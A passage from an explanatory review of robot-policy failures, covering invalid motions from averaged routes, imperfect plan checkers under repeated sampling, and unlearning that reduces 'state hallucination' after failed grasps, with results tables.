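where *H* is the probability of an invalid motion and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If *W*/*L* is 0.1, at least 8 percent of the motions are invalid. If it is 0.01, the minimum is 0.8 percent. A model can therefore make invalid motions rare by switching abruptly between routes, and it can avoid them by always going left. It can also choose a side first, as a separate decision, and then generate a path for that side.

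The argument doesn't apply to every robot policy. Some models generate actions as a series of discrete tokens, which doesn't meet the first assumption, and many tasks have only one connected set of safe motions. The paper's small experiments with artificial data fit the theory, but they don't show how often real robots fail for this reason.

Soh and Lim describe two further difficulties. In tasks such as inserting a peg, valid motions lie within a very narrow range, so the model must concentrate its output more as the tolerance shrinks. Generating a motion through many small refinements makes this easier. In long tasks, small risks also accumulate. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, a 50-step task succeeds only about 36 percent of the time.

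### When the check makes mistakes

A check can filter out invalid plans, but Soh and Lim show that repeated attempts with an imperfect check are also risky. In an invented example, 5 percent of a model's proposals would work, and the check accepts 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The robot carries out the first proposal that passes and gives up after 20 attempts.

| Outcome | Probability (%) |
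|---|---|
| Carries out a valid plan | 55.7 |
| Carries out an invalid plan | 11.7 |
| Gives up | 32.6 |

The check lets through only one in a hundred bad proposals, but bad proposals are so common that more than one in six of the plans the robot carries out would be invalid. If the robot were allowed more attempts, it would give up less often but carry out more invalid plans.

Soh and Lim's remedy is to use the result of each check to improve the next proposal instead of drawing another at random. Similarly, in World Action Agent, the model moves a gripper position that the planner has rejected. The theory suggests that this feedback matters most in long tasks, where almost no random proposal would succeed.

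### Carrying on after a failed grasp

An action can pass every check and still fail when the robot tries it. For example, the gripper might miss a cup, and the robot might then move to the table and open its empty gripper there. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call this behavior state hallucination in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, because the robot acts as if something happened when it did not.

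This problem partly affects SayCan. After the robot attempts a skill, SayCan adds it to the language model's list of steps whether or not it worked, so the language model has no record of a failure. The success estimate does use the new camera image, so it might give a low score to putting down a cup that the robot isn't holding.

Lee and colleagues changed the robot's policy instead of adding a check. They compared the policy's internal activations in successful runs with those in runs that contained a state hallucination, and identified the features that were stronger in each. They then trained the policy to weaken the hallucination-linked features in failed runs and strengthen the success-linked features in successful runs.

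| Simulated runs | Any state hallucination, before and after (%) | Carried on without the object, before and after (%) | Success without hallucination, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.0 to 44.0 | 38.0 to 20.0 | 16.0 to 52.0 |
| π0.5 | 40.0 to 22.9 | 7.6 to 3.8 | 39.0 to 52.4 |

The first column overstates how often the robots acted on a false belief, because it includes every run in which the gripper closed on empty air, which could also be caused by bad aim. Continuing the task without the object is clearer evidence of a false belief, and it was much rarer, especially for π0.5. OpenVLA generates discrete tokens, so Soh and Lim's argument about continuous noise can't explain its errors.

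Lee and colleagues also ran 50 trials on a real Franka robot arm, using both models. On average, the rate of success without hallucination rose by 20 percentage points, and the rate of failure with hallucination fell by 22 points. With so few trials, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the simulations also showed an improvement.

On average, the training also spoiled about 11 percent of the behavior that had been good before. A camera or touch sensor that checked each grasp could catch the same failures without changing the policy, though it would add a delay and might sometimes reject a grasp that had worked.
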